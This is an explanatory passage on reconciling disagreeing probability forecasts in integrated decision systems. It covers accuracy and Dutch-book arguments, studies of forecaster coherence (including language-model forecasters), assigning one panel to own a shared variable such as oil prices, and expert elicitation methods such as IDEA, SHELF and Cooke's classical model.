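Some philosophers find it odd to justify rules for belief by pointing to lost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an alternative based only on how close beliefs come to the truth. This alternative requires a way to score accuracy and the principle that a reasoner shouldn't choose an option if another does better in every possible case.

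The usual accuracy score is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) explain why the difference is squared. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for exaggerating to 0.65. If the penalty were the plain difference, exaggerating would reduce the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Scores that reward honest reports, as the Brier score does, are called proper.

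The council's two forecasts of high oil prices do worse together than a pair of 0.4s, whatever happens to oil.

| Forecasts used in the two modules | Total penalty if oil is high | Total penalty if oil is low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Predd and colleagues prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible case, and that no such replacement exists for a coherent set. The result holds for every proper score that varies continuously with the forecast, if the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events.

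A graph shows why, with the food module's forecast on one axis and the household module's on the other. Both forecasts concern the same event, so the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the two possible outcomes are its endpoints. The council's pair (0.2, 0.6) lies off the diagonal, and the nearest point on it is (0.4, 0.4). The move to that point is perpendicular to the diagonal, so by Pythagoras' theorem it reduces the squared distance to each endpoint by 0.08.

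The proof supports only some coherent replacements. As the table shows, using 0.2 in both modules would be much worse than the original pair if oil turned out high, and using 0.6 in both would be worse if it turned out low. Only common values between about 0.37 and 0.45 beat the original pair in both cases. The accuracy argument therefore gives the council no reason to adopt one panel's figure, though it may have other good reasons to do so, such as that panel's better data.

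The best compromise also depends on the score. The logarithmic score, another proper score, penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this score, the proof leads to 0.38 instead of 0.40. Critics have objected that a reasoner who doesn't know which score is right may have no single replacement that is better under all of them. This objection is weak for the council, because 0.40 beats the original pair under both scores. Some critics have also questioned the assumption that penalties should be added together, but later proofs reach the same conclusion under much weaker conditions, according to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021).

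A more important limitation here is that the compromise is guaranteed to improve accuracy only for the system that uses both forecasts, not for each panel. If oil turns out low, the food-production panel's own penalty is 0.04 with its original forecast and 0.16 with the compromise. Each panel is coherent on its own, so neither is guaranteed to become more accurate by adopting the compromise.

### How incoherent is too incoherent?

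The betting argument classifies prices only as coherent or incoherent, so it doesn't distinguish trivial slips from large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns probability 0.51 to both a claim and its negation. That person would pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that returns $1. The two-cent loss isn't a good measure of incoherence by itself, because doubling the bets would double the loss.

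Schervish and colleagues instead divide the guaranteed loss by the money at risk. For their rate of profit, this is the most the gambler could lose on each bet, summed over the bets. For their rate of loss, it is the same sum for the bookie. In both cases the gambler chooses the bets that maximize the rate.

For the council's two prices, the gambler risks 0.2 on the purchase and 0.4 on the sale to gain 0.4, so the rate of profit is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. The system risks 0.8 on one bet and 0.6 on the other, so its rate of loss is 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%. For the person in the encyclopedia's example, both rates are about 2%. When two modules give different probabilities for one event, the formulas reduce to

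rate of profit = gap / (1 − gap)

rate of loss = gap / (1 + gap)

A weakness of this score is that it depends only on the gap between the probabilities. It treats 0.01 and 0.11 the same as 0.45 and 0.55, although the first pair differs by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of only about 1.2. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use a measure that is more sensitive near 0 and 1. They calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker who pays out according to the logarithms of the probabilities. The first pair then scores about 0.057 and the second about 0.010. They count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, and the council's 0.2 and 0.6 score about 0.18.

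The two rates can also miss disagreements. Because the gambler looks for the best return on the money at risk, only the worst inconsistency affects the rates. If the council's panels had gaps of 0.4 on ten unrelated events instead of one, the rate of profit would still be 67%.

None of these measures accounts for the council's policies. A gap of 0.12 is enough to justify the fuel scheme, but even a gap of 0.4 costs nothing if no policy's effects depend on oil. To decide which disagreements to resolve first, an analyst would do better to multiply each gap by the money that depends on it in each module.

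Schervish and colleagues also find that an incoherent forecaster can make further judgements without becoming more incoherent. Suppose a forecaster divides oil prices into three ranges and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add to 0.9. The gambler's rate of profit is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%. The forecaster must now give a probability for the middle range, assuming the price isn't in the lowest. Any value between 0.375 and 0.5 leaves the gambler's rate unchanged. The ordinary rule for conditional probability gives 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and Schervish and colleagues prove that in such cases the rule always gives a value that doesn't raise the gambler's rate.

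### Whether incoherent forecasters are less accurate

Incoherence might also be a sign that a forecaster knows less. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) tested whether giving more weight to a group's more coherent members improved the group's average forecast. The weighted average was up to 30% better than one with equal weights.

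In two experiments, 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, they gave the probability that one statement was true, that it was false, that a rival statement was true, and that at least one of the two was true. One topic was whether Neil Armstrong or Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon. Only one of them can have been first, so the probability of "Armstrong or Aldrin" should equal the sum of the separate probabilities. A student's incoherence is the distance between their answers and the nearest answers that satisfy this rule.

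Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023). They first moved every student's answers to the nearest coherent ones, so that any further gain came only from weighting students by coherence. In the best case, the weights reduced the average error by 21.4%. But when they weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small if the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, and almost disappeared if they were next to each other. Coherence on a topic seems to indicate knowledge of that topic more than general forecasting skill.

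Collins and colleagues' explanation is that a student who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers even 60 questions apart, while one who is guessing will probably forget the earlier guess and contradict it. When the related statements are next to each other, anyone who knows the rule can make their answers add up, so coherence is weaker evidence of knowledge. Coherence also doesn't help identify people who are confidently wrong, because their answers are consistent too. Several studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no reliable link between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues think these studies were too small to detect one.

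Paleka and colleagues looked for the same link in eight language models from 2024. They took 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they had generated from news articles, then derived logically related questions from them. Each model answered every question separately. They then calculated the correlation between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that less consistent models were less accurate in exact proportion, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

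| Consistency check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rewording check is closest to the council's problem because it compares two probabilities for one event. However, its link with accuracy is among the less reliable ones. The strong result for conditional probabilities comes from a small group of models, and Paleka and colleagues note that part of it may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

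Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more accurate. Even a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass several of the checks.

This is consistent with Predd and colleagues' proof, which concerns the total penalty over all the related forecasts. Paleka and colleagues kept only the adjusted forecast for the original question, and that forecast can get worse even as the total penalty falls. The food-production panel's forecast, for example, gets worse when it is adjusted from 0.2 to 0.4 and oil turns out low.

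Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasons behind the forecasts. They ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches on groups of related questions, then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and revise the forecasts. They compared this method with several alternatives on 1,587 questions from mid-2026.

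| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Revising with the reasoning | −9.3% |
| Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% |
| Revising without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Asking an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% |

The last method removed every inconsistency that Yuan and colleagues measured, but it made the forecasts less accurate (lower scores are better). Most of the benefit of their own method depended on the reasoning. This suggests that it may be worth asking two panels why they differ before averaging their numbers, although the experiment only reconciled one forecaster's answers with each other.

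Separate questioning seems to matter for models much as it did for the students. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the language models tested did very well on two simple consistency checks, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible outcomes of a single event. Paleka and colleagues' models, by contrast, answered each related question without seeing the others. Panels that build their models separately are in a similar position.

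### Disagreement between coherent panels

All this evidence concerns forecasters who contradict themselves. The council's panels disagree with each other, but each has a coherent table, so weighting them by coherence would give them equal weight and wouldn't show which one to trust. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* addresses inconsistency between judges by finding the coherent forecasts closest to everything the judges reported. For the council, that means 0.4 in both modules. But closeness to the reports isn't evidence about oil, and the method doesn't necessarily produce the joint distribution that an integrating system needs.

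If the panels have different information, both may be well calibrated even though they disagree. A panel is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for its other forecasts. If both panels had the same information and there were one correct probability, one of them would be wrong by at least 0.2.

Suppose shipping disruptions occur in half of all years, and oil prices are high in 60% of those years and 20% of the others. A panel that follows shipping gives high prices a probability of 0.6 in years with disruptions and 0.2 in years without. A panel that doesn't follow it always gives 0.4, which is the correct frequency over all years. Both panels are perfectly calibrated, even though they disagree every year.

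In a year with a disruption, if the food module used 0.4 and the household module used 0.6, the fuel scheme would appear to save £0.8 million even though it would cost £1 million at either oil price. Neither panel would need to correct its forecasting method, but the system would need a single figure. For that year, 0.6 would be better because it takes the disruption into account, and averaging the two figures would lose some of that information.

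## Making one panel responsible for the shared variable

Designers of integrating systems prefer to keep the two panels from forecasting the oil price separately. They take the oil price out of both panels' models, make it a separate module, and assign it to the panel best qualified to run it. The other panels then report only what would happen at each oil price.

Barons and colleagues recommend making one panel responsible for the flood forecasts that may be hidden in the food-production and distribution panels' models. A meteorological panel can take over the forecasting. For each level of flooding, the production panel then estimates the crops lost and the distribution panel estimates the deliveries lost. In their design for the UK food system, they describe separating out the shared variable as the most efficient way to keep such a system coherent.

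### From two forecasts to one

Barons and colleagues find the shared variables by working backwards from the outcomes the decision centre cares about. They ask which experts could forecast an outcome and what those experts would need to know first, then ask the same questions about each of those inputs. In the food system, one chain runs from the population's health to the cost of a basket of food, then to the supply of particular fruits, the number of pollinating insects and the weather. They stop when the remaining inputs are known or too remote to affect the ranking of the policies much.

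To find the shared variables, an analyst needs each panel to list the uncertain quantities in its model, including any that it treats as fixed. A variable is shared if two panels ask for it, but requests alone can miss others, because a panel that already forecasts oil inside its own model has no reason to ask for it.

Some shared variables don't need a panel of their own. The variables furthest from the final outcomes tend to have the least effect on the policy scores, so Barons and colleagues often use a published estimate for them and ignore the uncertainty around it. All the modules still have to use the same estimate.

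The next step is to define the variable to suit the panels that receive it. Farmers might buy fertiliser in spring, for example, while households use most of their heating in winter. An annual average oil price would suit neither panel, so the owner would have to supply a joint distribution of seasonal prices. Barons and colleagues insist that the owner's output match the receiving panel's needs exactly, and warn that experts from different fields can easily misunderstand each other on this point. An owner whose model normally produces something else may have to build a small extra model to convert it.

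The council then has to name the owner. This may not require a new body, because Barons and colleagues found that their expert panels largely mirrored ones that government agencies and other organisations had already set up.

Finally, the other panels report their results for each oil price and each policy. The owner supplies one distribution if the policies can't affect the variable, and one for each policy if they can. A county council can't affect the world oil price, so it needs only one distribution for oil, but it might need several for local rents.

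Suppose the council appoints an energy panel, which gives high oil prices a probability of 0.4. The other two panels estimate what the council would spend on emergency help next year, with and without the hardship fund. The fund itself costs £5 million.

| Council spending (£ million) | Oil high | Oil low | Expected, with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fund: food | 12 | 4 | 7.2 |
| No fund: household bills | 15 | 3 | 7.8 |
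| **No fund: total** | 27 | 7 | 15.0 |
| Fund: food | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Fund: household bills | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Fund: fixed cost | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| **Fund: total** | 20 | 10 | 14.0 |

The first expected value is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2, and the others work the same way. The fund saves the council £1 million on average. If the energy panel changes its probability to q, nobody else has to do any new work, because the expected totals are

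no fund: 7 + 20q

fund: 10 + 10q

The fund is cheaper whenever q is above 0.3. The system now also scores the subsidised fuel scheme from the previous section correctly. When q is 0.4, the scheme adds £4.6 million to food costs and takes £3.6 million off household costs, for a net loss of £1 million.

If the council also wants to avoid risk, the panels need to report a variance for each oil price as well as a mean. The total variance is the average of these variances plus the variance from not knowing the oil price. Without the fund, spending is £20 million higher when oil is high, so the oil price adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 20² = 96 to the variance. With the fund, the difference is £10 million and the oil price adds 24. If everything else adds 9 in both cases, the standard deviation is about £10.2 million without the fund and £5.7 million with it. Barons and colleagues point out that when an input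 is very uncertain, a cautious centre will tend to prefer policies that work well across a wide range of its values.

### Precedence between overlapping panels

A council without an energy panel can make one of its two existing panels responsible for the oil price. Smith and colleagues describe this arrangement with a diagram in which lines without arrows join related variables. Each panel looks after a clique, which is a set of variables that are all joined to one another. The food-production panel's clique is {oil, food} and the household-costs panel's is {oil, bills}. The shared variable, oil, is called the separator.

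Both panels would normally supply a distribution for the separator. Smith and colleagues' solution is to give one panel precedence, use its distribution and ignore the other's. The second panel then supplies only a conditional distribution for its remaining variables. If the food-production panel has precedence, the joint distribution is

P(oil, food, bills) = P₁(oil, food) × P₂(bills given oil)

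where P₁ comes from the food-production panel and P₂ from the household-costs panel. If the household-costs panel has precedence, it is

P(oil, food, bills) = P₂(oil, bills) × P₁(food given oil)

Each version is equivalent to a Bayesian network with a single source for oil. The two networks use the same conditional distributions and differ only in whether the probability of high oil prices is 0.2 or 0.6. With the energy panel's 0.4 instead, the same network gives a probability of 0.36 that food is expensive and bills are high in the same year.

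If the panels share two variables, such as oil prices and winter weather, the panel with precedence has to supply a joint distribution for both. Alternatively, a different panel can own each variable, as long as one panel conditions on the other's variable. For example, an oil panel might report one distribution for prices after a mild winter and another after a cold one.

Precedence also prevents the circular contradictions that can arise among three panels. But a panel that supplies C given A and B has to know how C depends on both, which may be harder than judging one pair at a time.

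Smith and colleagues suggest that ordinary probabilities may not be ideal when cliques overlap. They mention a possible alternative, belief functions, which let a reasoner leave some belief uncommitted.

### What the panels have to agree on

Delegation depends on the agreements described earlier, which cover the policies, the utility function, the network's structure and who is expert on what. Smith and colleagues exclude any policies that are illegal or unacceptable. For the county council, the remaining policies were the lawful ways to carry out central government's cuts to services for vulnerable people.

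The agreement on utility doesn't have to include exact numbers. For example, everyone might agree that a policy's score is a weighted sum of separate scores for health, education and cost. The council can set the weights later.

Experts agree on the model's structure by agreeing which information is irrelevant to what, as with the missing arrow between food and bills. They can discuss this in ordinary language, without probabilities. If they strongly disagree about whether a link exists, Barons and colleagues include it at first and check later whether the evidence supports it. Barons and colleagues usually leave a link out if most of the experts think it would be weak.

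Once the other panels accept the energy panel as the expert on oil, they have to use its judgments about oil, but only when they work on the system. Members of the household-costs panel can still privately believe that 0.6 is right. Smith and colleagues expect a system to contain only the beliefs that all its experts would be willing to present as a defensible common position.

Multiplying the panels' figures together also requires the panels' uncertainties to be independent. Suppose the energy panel's 0.4 is an average of two equally likely cases. The probability of high oil prices is 0.2 if Gulf exports recover and 0.6 if they don't. The food-production panel's 0.8 for dear food in a high-oil year might also be an average, of 0.7 if exports recover and 0.9 if they don't. The probability of high oil prices and dear food together is then

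0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34

But multiplying the two averages gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The panels also share a second variable, Gulf exports, and one panel needs to be responsible for it too. Even if the uncertainties are independent at first, new data can make them dependent later.

### Shell's exploration portfolio

Shell was the petroleum firm mentioned earlier, whose ventures all used one list of oil prices. Sam Savage, Stefan Scholtes and Daniel Zweidler describe the case in the first part of *Probability Management* (INFORMS, 2006). Before 2003, Shell's exploration business was highly decentralised. After the firm brought it under one global organisation, the regions still competed each year for a limited budget. Shell ranked their proposals and funded them from the top until the money ran out, but it also funded some low-ranking ones because of local commitments.

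The new system separated local uncertainties from global ones. The second half of INFORMS's *Probability Management* (2006) explains that engineers in each venture (a group of projects in one region) estimated how much oil and gas it might contain, but took oil and gas prices from a shared library that the firm updated once a year. The team assumed that volumes in different ventures were independent, but all the ventures' values depended on the same prices. The team also built separate libraries for different global scenarios, so that managers could see how each would affect their strategy.

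Experienced explorers and economists reviewed the inputs and questioned the engineers and managers in the field. According to INFORMS, explorers tend to be very optimistic and often fail to recognise the full range of outcomes. Savage and his co-authors propose that firms give a "Chief Probability Officer" the authority to certify distributions. Few people in a firm can estimate a distribution, and even fewer have the authority to get the whole firm to accept it.

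Managers who had been asking how their own venture ranked began to ask what it contributed to the portfolio, and Shell used the approach for a second year. This account comes from the system's developers and doesn't include a measure of whether Shell's investments improved. They also acknowledge unsolved problems with incentives and data quality. Data quality was still Zweidler's main concern eight years later, in INFORMS's *Probability Management 2.0* (2014). By then Lockheed Martin was storing its own reusable libraries, and firms could get some distributions from outside bodies, such as those for earthquake magnitudes from the US Geological Survey.

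Shell is therefore good evidence that a large organisation can run such a system, but only weak evidence that the system leads to better decisions.

### The Eurosystem's common assumptions

The Eurosystem, made up of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro countries, also uses common inputs, but most of them are single paths. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) assume that oil will average $96.90 a barrel in 2026, $82.20 in 2027 and $77.10 in 2028. The same path affects the projections for consumer spending, exports and food prices. The ECB publishes new projections every three months. According to its *Macroeconomic projections* (2026), the September projection for inflation in 2026 was 3.0%, the same as in June.

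The June assumptions for different variables come from different places:

| Variable | Source of the common assumption |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas prices | Futures prices over the ten working days to 21 May 2026 |
| Exchange rates | Average over the same ten days, held constant to 2028 |
| Prices paid to farmers | A statistical model run by the staff |
| Price of permits in the EU's new carbon market | The European Commission's assumption, because too few permits have been traded |

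For oil, the "owner" is in effect a rule for reading the futures market. This makes the assumption easy to check and hard to adjust for one's own purposes. But the assumption also includes any risk premium in futures prices, and it can quickly become outdated. Slides from the ECB (2026) plot the June path next to the futures curve of 15 June, so readers can see how the market has moved since the cut-off date.

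A common path prevents one part of the projections from using expensive oil while another uses cheap oil. But it doesn't provide the probabilities that a council would need to calculate expected utilities. The June projections include three alternative scenarios for the energy shock, but the staff explicitly give them no probabilities. Projected inflation in 2027 is 1.8% in the milder scenario, 2.3% in the baseline, 3.0% in the adverse scenario and 5.3% in the severe one. With invented probabilities of 0.25, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1 for these four cases, average inflation would be 2.65%, well above the baseline. A model that runs only the central path can therefore underestimate the average when the worst cases are much worse than the others.

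Single paths also can't show how two variables move together. The June assumptions have oil falling by 32% by the end of 2028 while the euro stays at $1.17. That may be a reasonable convention for a baseline, but a council whose costs depend on both would need to know how likely it is that oil will be expensive while the euro is weak.

### Objections to a single owner

Delegation may discard some of what the displaced panel knows because, as a pooling rule, it gives one panel a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. The displaced panel still contributes its knowledge of how its own subject responds to oil, which is probably where most of its expertise lies, but it may also know something useful about oil itself.

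In the earlier example, shipping disruptions occur in half of all years and raise the probability of high oil prices from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the household-costs panel follows shipping, but the energy panel doesn't and always gives the probability as 0.4. Using that figure, the council sets up the hardship fund every year and spends £14 million on average. If it knew about the disruptions, it would set up the fund only in disrupted years. It would then expect to spend £16 million in those years and £11 million in the others, an average of £13.5 million. Ignoring the household-costs panel's knowledge therefore costs the council £0.5 million a year on average.

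The council can avoid this loss if the household-costs panel passes its shipping reports to the energy panel. Smith and colleagues recommend requiring any panel with new evidence relevant to another panel's subject to give it to that panel immediately. This works for evidence that people can write down and share, but less well for an expert's instinct.

Smith and colleagues also argue that some knowledge should stay out of the system. They imagine an unpublished study suggesting that scientists have grossly exaggerated the number of cancers caused by radiation after Chernobyl. The health panel might find it convincing, but a government could not easily defend a decision based on it. Leaving the study out makes the system easier to defend, though not necessarily more accurate, since the study might be right. Smith and colleagues accept that the beliefs encoded in the system will be conservative,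 and suggest considering such evidence alongside its results.

The second objection is that an owner's mistake affects every module. If the panels made their own forecasts, some of their errors might cancel out. The hardship-fund example shows this advantage. Suppose each forecaster's probability is typically off by 0.1, and the panels' errors are independent. The table compares the typical errors in the council's expected spending without the fund.

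| Source of the probability | Typical error in expected spending |
|---|---|
| One owner, used in both modules | £2.0 million |
| Each panel's own forecast, used in its own module | £1.44 million |
| Average of the two panels' forecasts, used in both modules | £1.41 million |

With one owner, the error is 20 × 0.1 = 2. With separate forecasts, the food module's error is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 and the household module's is 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, which combine to √(0.8² + 1.2²) = 1.44. Averaging two independent forecasts divides the typical error by √2, which gives 2 / √2 = 1.41.

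So the benefit comes from having two forecasts, and the council can keep that benefit without being incoherent. The energy panel could consult several forecasters, combine their views and issue one distribution. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because oil forecasters follow the same news and markets and tend to make similar errors.

A single forecast is also easier to check. The council knows the fund is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.3, so it can concentrate on whether the energy panel's 0.4 could be too high by 0.1 or more. This is harder in a system that stores only finished results. At Shell, changing the price distribution meant regenerating the whole library, which was too slow to do during a meeting.

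When the owner corrects a mistake, the correction also reaches every module. Between March and June 2026, the Eurosystem raised its assumed oil price for 2026 by 19%. Projected inflation for that year rose from 2.6% to 3.0%, which the ECB attributes largely to assuming higher energy and food prices.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may disagree about who should own the variable. In the council's case, the choice of owner could decide the policy, so someone who already knew both panels' forecasts could choose the owner to get the policy they wanted. If the food-production panel owns the oil price, the probability is 0.2, and the council expects to spend £11 million without the fund and £12 million with it. If the household-costs panel owns it, the probability is 0.6, and the council expects to spend £19 million without the fund and £16 million with it.

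The council should therefore choose the owner before it sees the forecasts, and record its reasons. Good reasons include better data, a better forecasting record, and having nothing to gain from the result. Shell's regional managers were competing for money, and a high oil price would probably have made their ventures look better, so it made sense to take prices from a central library. The file format that Savage and Thibault describe can record who approved a distribution and the date, so an auditor can find out who was responsible.

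None of this helps if the centre works like a court, because the two sides are unlikely to accept the same expert. Even in a more cooperative centre, both panels may have equally good claims to be responsible for the variable. For example, the food-production panel might know more about how oil supplies affect farming, and the household-costs panel more about domestic energy markets, while neither is an expert on the world oil price. The council could then form an oil panel with members from both, but it would still have to produce one distribution from experts who disagree.

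## Eliciting one distribution from experts who disagree

To get one distribution for the oil price, the council could bring together members of the food-production and household-costs panels, perhaps with an outside energy economist, for a structured elicitation, which is a fixed procedure for obtaining probability judgements from experts. The best-known procedures differ mainly in how they handle the disagreement that remains at the end.

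| Procedure | How the experts interact | What happens to remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Usually through anonymous written summaries | The facilitator reports a median or average |
| IDEA | Open discussion between two rounds of private estimates | The facilitator averages the second estimates |
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees what an impartial observer would believe |
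| Classical model | No interaction needed | The analyst gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions |

In these procedures, experts usually give a few quantiles rather than draw a whole distribution. Quantiles are values that the quantity has a stated chance of falling below. Suppose an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for next year's average oil price are $60, $85 and $120. This expert thinks the price is equally likely to be above or below $85, with a 5% chance each of being under $60 or over $120. An analyst then fits a distribution to these figures.

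### Delphi and IDEA

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts answer again. The rounds usually end after a set number or when the answers stop changing. The experts never have to meet, but the method needs some adjustment before it can produce distributions (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*).

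IDEA is a modified Delphi with a discussion in the middle. The letters stand for its steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert reads the background material and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
2. Discuss. The facilitator shows everyone's estimates without names, and the group talks about why they differ.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of figures.
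4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines the second set mathematically.

The discussion is meant to share information and clear up differences in how participants understand the question. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the procedure to rank emerging issues, participants don't seek consensus on the scores. Facilitators can adapt the details. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, experts write a rationale for each estimate, and the facilitators summarise the first round by its median to reduce the effect of one extreme answer.

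When experts estimate several related quantities, averaging each one separately can produce figures that are inconsistent with each other. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate the size of a country's economy per head, its population and the economy's total size. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third, but the averages do not. The average per-head figure of 103 thousand times the average population of 30 million is 3,090 billion, while the average total is 3,016 billion. Taking medians can also produce inconsistent figures. An oil panel that estimated the dollar price, the exchange rate and the price in pounds could have the same problem, so it should estimate two of them and calculate the third.

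### The pollinator workshop

Barons and colleagues used IDEA for a part of the UK food system where published evidence was limited. They needed probabilities for how weather, disease and the surrounding environment affect the numbers of honey bees, other bees and other pollinating insects such as hoverflies. Barons, Hanea and colleagues later published the elicitation in *Assessment of the response of pollinator abundance to environmental pressures* (2018).

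Eleven experts from fields including farming, wild pollinators, insect viruses and mathematical epidemiology took part. They received a common reading list beforehand and added to it. One of them came a day early to help the analysts word the questions. The workshop began with an explanation of common biases, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of.

Even after this preparation, the experts changed the analysts' definition of a supportive environment from at least one hectare of open flowers to at least 15% semi-natural land, a measure that their field uses more often. Under the original definition, they might have pictured different landscapes and so seemed to disagree about bees. Any panel that supplies the system with a forecast of the environment now has to forecast the share of semi-natural land.

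Each expert then gave a lowest, highest and best estimate for 16 combinations of conditions. The analysts plotted the anonymous answers beside the group's average. The experts discussed the answers, including those they agreed on, and noted any argument that had changed their minds. They then answered all the questions again with their original figures in front of them. They agreed to answer test questions online afterwards.

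The experts supplied conditional probabilities, but a mixed oil panel could use the same steps for the oil price. The workshop shows that people from quite different fields can complete the procedure, but we can't tell from it whether their second answers were more accurate than their first.

### SHELF

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group produces the distribution itself. Williams and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The experts practise on a toy problem, then state their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). The facilitator fits a distribution to each person's figures and shows the group all the distributions. The group discusses the differences and works towards a single distribution. The facilitator then reads out what this distribution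 implies, and the group adjusts it if something looks wrong.

Experts with different careers may never come to hold the same beliefs. In SHELF, the panel therefore considers what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. Suppose one member of the oil panel still puts the probability of high prices at 0.2 and another at 0.6. Both might accept that such an observer would put it at about 0.35, without changing their own views.

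The experts may still split into two camps, each with its own distribution. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical-trial elicitations, reports a suggestion to divide experts into optimistic and pessimistic subgroups when their judgements vary greatly. This describes the disagreement well, but an integrating system would still need a way to derive one distribution from the two.

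### The classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model lets the experts disagree and uses test questions to decide how much weight to give each one. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.

With 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, each answer creates four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the 50% quantile, from there to the 95% quantile, and above it. If an expert's stated probabilities are right, the true values should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With p for these expected shares, s for the observed shares and N for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

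T = 2N × the sum over the bins of s × ln(s / p)

A bin with no true values adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true values fall into the bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Then

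T = 20 × (0.2 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4 / 0.45)) = 0.89

and the calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so more of the true values land outside them. If the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, T is 15.0 and the score is only 0.002.

The information score rewards narrow distributions. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If that gives a range from $28 to $172, the expert with quantiles of $60, $85 and $120 has bins that take up 0.222, 0.174, 0.243 and 0.361 of it. Calling these shares r, the information score is

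the sum over the bins of p × ln(p / r) = 0.53

An expert with quantiles of $75, $85 and $100 would score 1.29. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
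| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Average information | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Probability of high oil prices | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The common distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Here it gives high oil prices a probability of 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.27, so the council would not set up the hardship fund. With equal weights the probability would be 0.5, and the council would set up the fund.

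Calibration largely determines the weights. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by sounding certain. The scheme includes the cut-off so that experts get their highest expected score in the long run by reporting what they believe. Many analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

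### Agreeing on a distribution or on a method

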